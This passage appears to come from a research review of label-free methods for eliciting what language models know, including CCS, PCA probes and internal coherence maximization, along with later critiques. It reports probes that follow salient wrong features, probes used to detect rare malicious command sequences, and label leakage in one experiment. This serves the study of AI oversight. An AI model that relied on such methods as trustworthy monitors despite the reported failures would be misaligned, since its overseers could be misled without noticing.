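Canavan and colleagues tested whether these problems arise on more realistic data. They assumed that a user has difficult questions without labels, an easier task with labels, and a language model that has had no further training after learning to predict text. They compared three groups of methods:

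- Prompting methods ask the model directly. One of them repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back as examples, as a cheaper alternative to Wen and colleagues' search for consistent labels.
- Label-free probes include CCS, PCA and random directions.
- The easy-to-hard probe learns from labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also work on the difficult questions.

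Each label-free probe was scored with whichever sign gave the higher AUROC, a choice that requires labels. The layer used was also the one at which CCS worked best on unmodified maths problems. The scores are therefore somewhat better than a user without labels could expect.

The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B and school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions at random:

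| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave this solution's answer | a drop of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra or altered punctuation | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | within 2 points |

These figures describe most methods, but not all. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three to the model. The small effect of tense shows that an irrelevant feature can be present in every question without affecting the probes much.

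They also used data in which the competing feature occurs naturally. The first set was the public statements labeled for both facts and politics. Every method's labels matched the politics when the prompt asked about politics, but only one kind of method produced labels that matched the facts when the prompt asked about facts. The second set was comments on news articles. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The wording of the question was supposed to select the feature, but it mostly failed.

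The next tests varied the proportion of correct answers. If every training solution is correct, the "true" text is always the true one, so the average subtracted in step 2 includes the effect of being true, and the probes should do worse. CCS and PCA did perform much worse in that case. The same reasoning predicts failure when every training solution is incorrect, but there they did as well as on a balanced set or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. One untested possibility is that wrong solutions vary more in how wrong they look to the model, which would leave a signal for the probe to detect.

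Detecting rare attacks among computer commands is a more realistic case. Each sequence had ten commands, and the malicious ones downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When the training sets were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those sets, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model, for which CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

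Label-free methods also did poorly on balanced command data. In a summary of the same study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to distracting features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would learn almost nothing about safety. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could gain accuracy by recognizing that model's style.

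Finally, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the opinions scores in the middle. With G for the maths scores and P for the political ones, they measured:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

If maths solutions score +1 or −1 equally often and every opinion scores 0, the result is 100%. If opinions also score +1 or −1 equally often, it is 50%. If the probe mainly separates maths from politics, with one topic's scores clustered around +1, the other's around −1, and a variance of 0.1 within each group, the result is about 5%.

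With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But every method without labels for these questions stayed below 60% on the confidence measure, so the scores for opinions were about as extreme as those for maths. Some label-free probes learned to tell maths from politics. The method that feeds the model's answers back as examples marked all politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of maths and political questions is artificial. The large difference between the two kinds of text probably made it easier for probes to separate them.

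They tried two remedies. The first was to train a probe on both the CCS loss and the labeled number comparisons, hoping that the easy labels would exclude the wrong features. The second was to combine 128 or 256 probes. In one version, a probe received a weight of +1 if it agreed with the group so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This makes the probes point the same way, but if most of them track a professor's opinion, the group will too, as with the cartels of classifiers.

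Neither remedy was reliable. Combining PCA directions was the only approach that followed the facts more than the politics in the public statements, but it did not avoid the toxicity feature in the news comments. The tests covered only the Llama 3.1 family and did not include methods that retrain the whole model.

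## Language models that label their own data, 2025 to 2026

Wen and colleagues had a model label a whole data set through ordinary prompts, without probing its activations, and then trained it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts from a pretrained model, one trained only to predict the next word. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break few logical rules.

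### Labels that predict one another

To score one label, ICM puts all the other examples in the prompt with their current labels and records the probability the model gives to the label in question. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples)

Here D is the labeled set, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The full score is α × P(D) − I(D), where I(D) counts the contradictions between labels and α sets the weight of P(D) relative to I(D).

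Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on a test of computer code is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 90% | −0.42 | 0 |
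| True, false, true, false | 80% | −0.89 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 95% | −0.21 | 2 |
| False, true, true, false | 40% | −3.67 | 0 |

Maximizing mutual predictability alone would give the same label to every example, which the logical rule penalizes. The labels in the last row satisfy the rule but follow no single idea, so they are hard to predict. The reversed labels in the second row satisfy the rule and are fairly predictable. They miss the top score only because the model already associates honesty with harmlessness.

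Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. Give eight random examples random labels.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
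4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it with probability e^(change/T), where T falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the start and 2% after 1,000 steps, so it can leave a poor solution early on. Step 3 is necessary because maximizing the score alone still left many contradictions.

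### Accuracy compared with true labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested models on four tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths task and Llama 3.1 70B for the others. The table shows test accuracy after training on labels from different sources. The supplied labels are correct answers, except in Alpaca, where each comes from a single crowd worker.

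| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on 100 of the blog pairs, so the model could do a task that people mostly couldn't. Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were too good to be true, so they reran the method on unlabeled copies of the data. A co-author also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

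Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. A variant of ICM labeled 5,000 pairs of replies by whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. This variant divides the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part, so the examples don't have to fit into one prompt. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores from it.

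Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated this assistant, trained without human labels, about as highly on average as one trained in the same way on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues that introduced ICM, had reported a clearer advantage with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a preference model favored the assistant trained without human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, reward models trained on 5,000 human labels were on average more accurate than those trained on the same number of ICM labels. ICM still did better when only 512 human labels were available.

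### The prompt as symmetry breaker

The logical rules exclude some wrong solutions but not others.

| Rule | All "true" | All "false" | Every label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" get opposite labels | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Two different answers to one question can't both be true | excluded | allowed | excluded only if a question has two different wrong answers |

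Something else must therefore determine which labeling is the right way round. Wen and colleagues found that the random starting labels don't. On TruthfulQA with the 8B model, starting from eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately. If the starting labels had determined the direction, the search would have ended with nearly every answer reversed.

The direction must come from the wording of the prompt and what the model learned in pretraining. Each TruthfulQA example ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model already connects "True" with claims of a certain kind. The prompt plays the same role as Yarowsky's seed words for "plant". It can also affect which feature the labels follow. For the six web pages, a prompt that asks for course pages could favor grouping them by whether they are course pages over grouping them by whether they are in English.

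ICM works only for a distinction the model already associates with the words in the prompt. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the prompt or the poems indicated that the sun mattered, though a few labeled pairs could have. Canavan and colleagues found with the public statements that even naming the feature isn't always enough.

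### Random labels do much of the work

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on ICM, tested which of its parts matter. They measured how much of the accuracy gap each simpler method closes between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labeled examples in its prompt. If accuracy is 50% without examples and 70% with them, a method that reaches 60% closes half the gap.

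| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated self-labeling with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels show a model what the task looks like and which words to answer with, but they can't teach it which answers are right. For that, the model relies on what it already knows. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompting with correct labels. On the maths problems, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

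Repeated self-labeling closed most of the remaining gap. The model first labels a batch of examples without help. Eight of those examples, with the labels it gave them, go into the prompt for labeling a second batch, and 128 examples from the second batch go into the final prompt. Each prompt has equal numbers of examples labeled "true" and "false". This balance is outside information, like the ratio of course pages to other pages in Blum and Mitchell's co-training, and it helps prevent the model from giving every example the same label. Choosing only the most confident labels for the next prompt made little difference after two rounds.

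None of these methods searches for mutually predictable labels. In the forum discussion of the post by Wen and colleagues, a mentor of the follow-up project wrote that the project had made them more skeptical that mutual predictability matters much in ICM. Another researcher who had tried to replicate the work thought logical consistency and words such as "truthfulness" in the prompts mattered more. However, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that self-labeling may raise mutual predictability indirectly, since the model sees earlier labels when it chooses each new one. Their test shows that ICM's compute-heavy search is mostly unnecessary on these tasks, but mutual predictability could still be the reason self-labeling works.

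How closely label-free methods matched training on correct labels also depended on the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. A likely reason is that the model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels, while its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at this size.

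### A collapse and a leak

Shrivastava and colleagues also reran the published ICM code, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished labeling 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems.

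To stop the search at its best point, a user would need to know when accuracy peaks, but they can't measure accuracy without labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods could therefore fail unnoticed in real use.

The TruthfulQA result has a different problem. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule as a ban on two different answers both being true, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in the experiments used the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

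If a model recognizes one of a question's four wrong answers as wrong and guesses on the other three, it labels 2.5 of the four correctly on average. Under this rule, recognizing that one answer lets it label all four correctly. The 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA is therefore not a fully label-free result. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on this task dropped only moderately without the consistency rule, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of the accuracy, but it does make the comparison with true labels unreliable.

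The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which tends to make Llama models predict numbers instead of words. Removing it improved the model's accuracy slightly without examples and more with randomly labeled examples. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples, compared with about 65% in the original study. They weren't sure why the results differed, but if theirs is right, the model needed little help to do better than people.

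ICM is also slow, because each step recalculates the probability of every label in the set. Labeling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, which is 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. The simpler methods need a number of runs proportional to n.

### Which older guarantees still apply

Repeated self-labeling is a form of self-training, and the logical rules are a compatibility requirement like the one in co-training. But the mathematical guarantees for those older methods mostly don't apply to language models that label their own data.

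Blum and Mitchell's theorem needs a weak hint whose errors are independent of the second view, but here the same network supplies the hint and all the later labels. If it wrongly treats a certain kind of claim as true, it will mislabel most claims of that kind, and the mistakes will support one another. Wen and colleagues found some evidence that ICM's errors are systematic. The model did substantially better with ICM's labels than with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. They attribute this to ICM's labels fitting the model's own understanding of the task.

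Wei and colleagues' theorem about pseudo-labels allows dependent errors, but the starting labels must be wrong on fewer than a third of the examples in every class. Without examples in the prompt, Wen and colleagues' models were right on 48% of the maths solutions, 50% of the Alpaca pairs and 60% of the TruthfulQA answers. Some of these figures may be too low because of the stray space, but as measured, none of them meets the condition.

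Balcan and Blum's counting argument also applies here, but it helps little. For 1,024 pairs of opposite claims, requiring opposite labels within each pair reduces the possible labelings from 2²⁰⁴⁸ to 2¹⁰²⁴. Either claim in a pair can still be labeled true, so the choice depends on the model's prior.

### Supervision from the pretrained model

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of this prior in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They consider the procedure semi-supervised because the supervision comes from pretraining, even though the labeling step uses no labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model. This resembles ICM's score, except that each answer is predicted only from the answers before it, not from all the others.

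The difference affects the choice between a labeling and its reverse. Suppose a model assigns 88% probability to two claims both being true, 10% to both being false, and 1% to each case where only one is true, so the claims have a 98% chance of sharing a label.

| Labels | Coherence (bits) | Mutual predictability (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Both false | −3.32 | −0.28 |
| One true, one false | −6.64 | −9.93 |

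Both scores favor "both true", coherence by 3.1 bits and mutual predictability by only 0.2. Once each label is easy to predict from the others, ICM's score reflects little of the model's initial estimate of which labeling was more plausible. The search may still use that estimate in its early steps, when the prompt contains few labels.

Qiu and colleagues proved a bound that links coherence to accuracy. Suppose N random examples have correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the examples differs from its accuracy on those N by at most:

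√[(−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

For a set of answers with a coherence of −50 bits and δ = 5%, this is 23 percentage points with 1,000 labeled examples and 7 with 10,000. ICM has no labeled examples of its task, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretraining data substitutes for the labels, but their claim that maximizing coherence alone then gives the same result is a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument. They also proved that the best prior for a worst-case version of the bound is the one closest to the process that generated the data, and they treat a pretrained model as the best available approximation. They caution that a better lower bound on accuracy doesn't guarantee better accuracy, and they didn't compare their method with alternatives.

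The conjecture also implies that the number of unlabeled examples should be similar to the number of relevant labeled examples the model has, in effect, already seen. Too many unlabeled examples could overwhelm the supervision from pretraining. That would fit the collapses at 30,000 examples, although the confirmation bias seen in the image networks would also explain them.

In their own experiment, Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly re-answer 100 maths questions with its other answers in the prompt. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Early runs sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so the researchers generated half of each new batch using the original prompt.

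### Coherent answers that are wrong

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. They reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining data and so start with low coherence, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the right answers. Their reply is persuasive for errors that the training text as a whole contradicts, but weaker for errors that most of the text shares, since the prior would favor them.

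Shrivastava and colleagues raise the same concern about more capable models. They see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because the techniques may fail where a human belief is consistent, salient and wrong. Wen was more optimistic in a forum comment, arguing that bringing out what a model knows is a separate problem from supervising models more capable than their supervisors, and that methods with little or no supervision "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". The model did better than the annotators on the blog-post task, which offers some support for his view, but that task doesn't test Shrivastava and colleagues' concern about widespread false beliefs.

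In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments in three benchmark data sets. They chose a label-free method partly because people hold different moral frameworks, which makes correct labels hard to define. That disagreement could also mean that several sets of labels are coherent, in which case the prompt's wording and the most common views in the training text would influence which set ICM returns.
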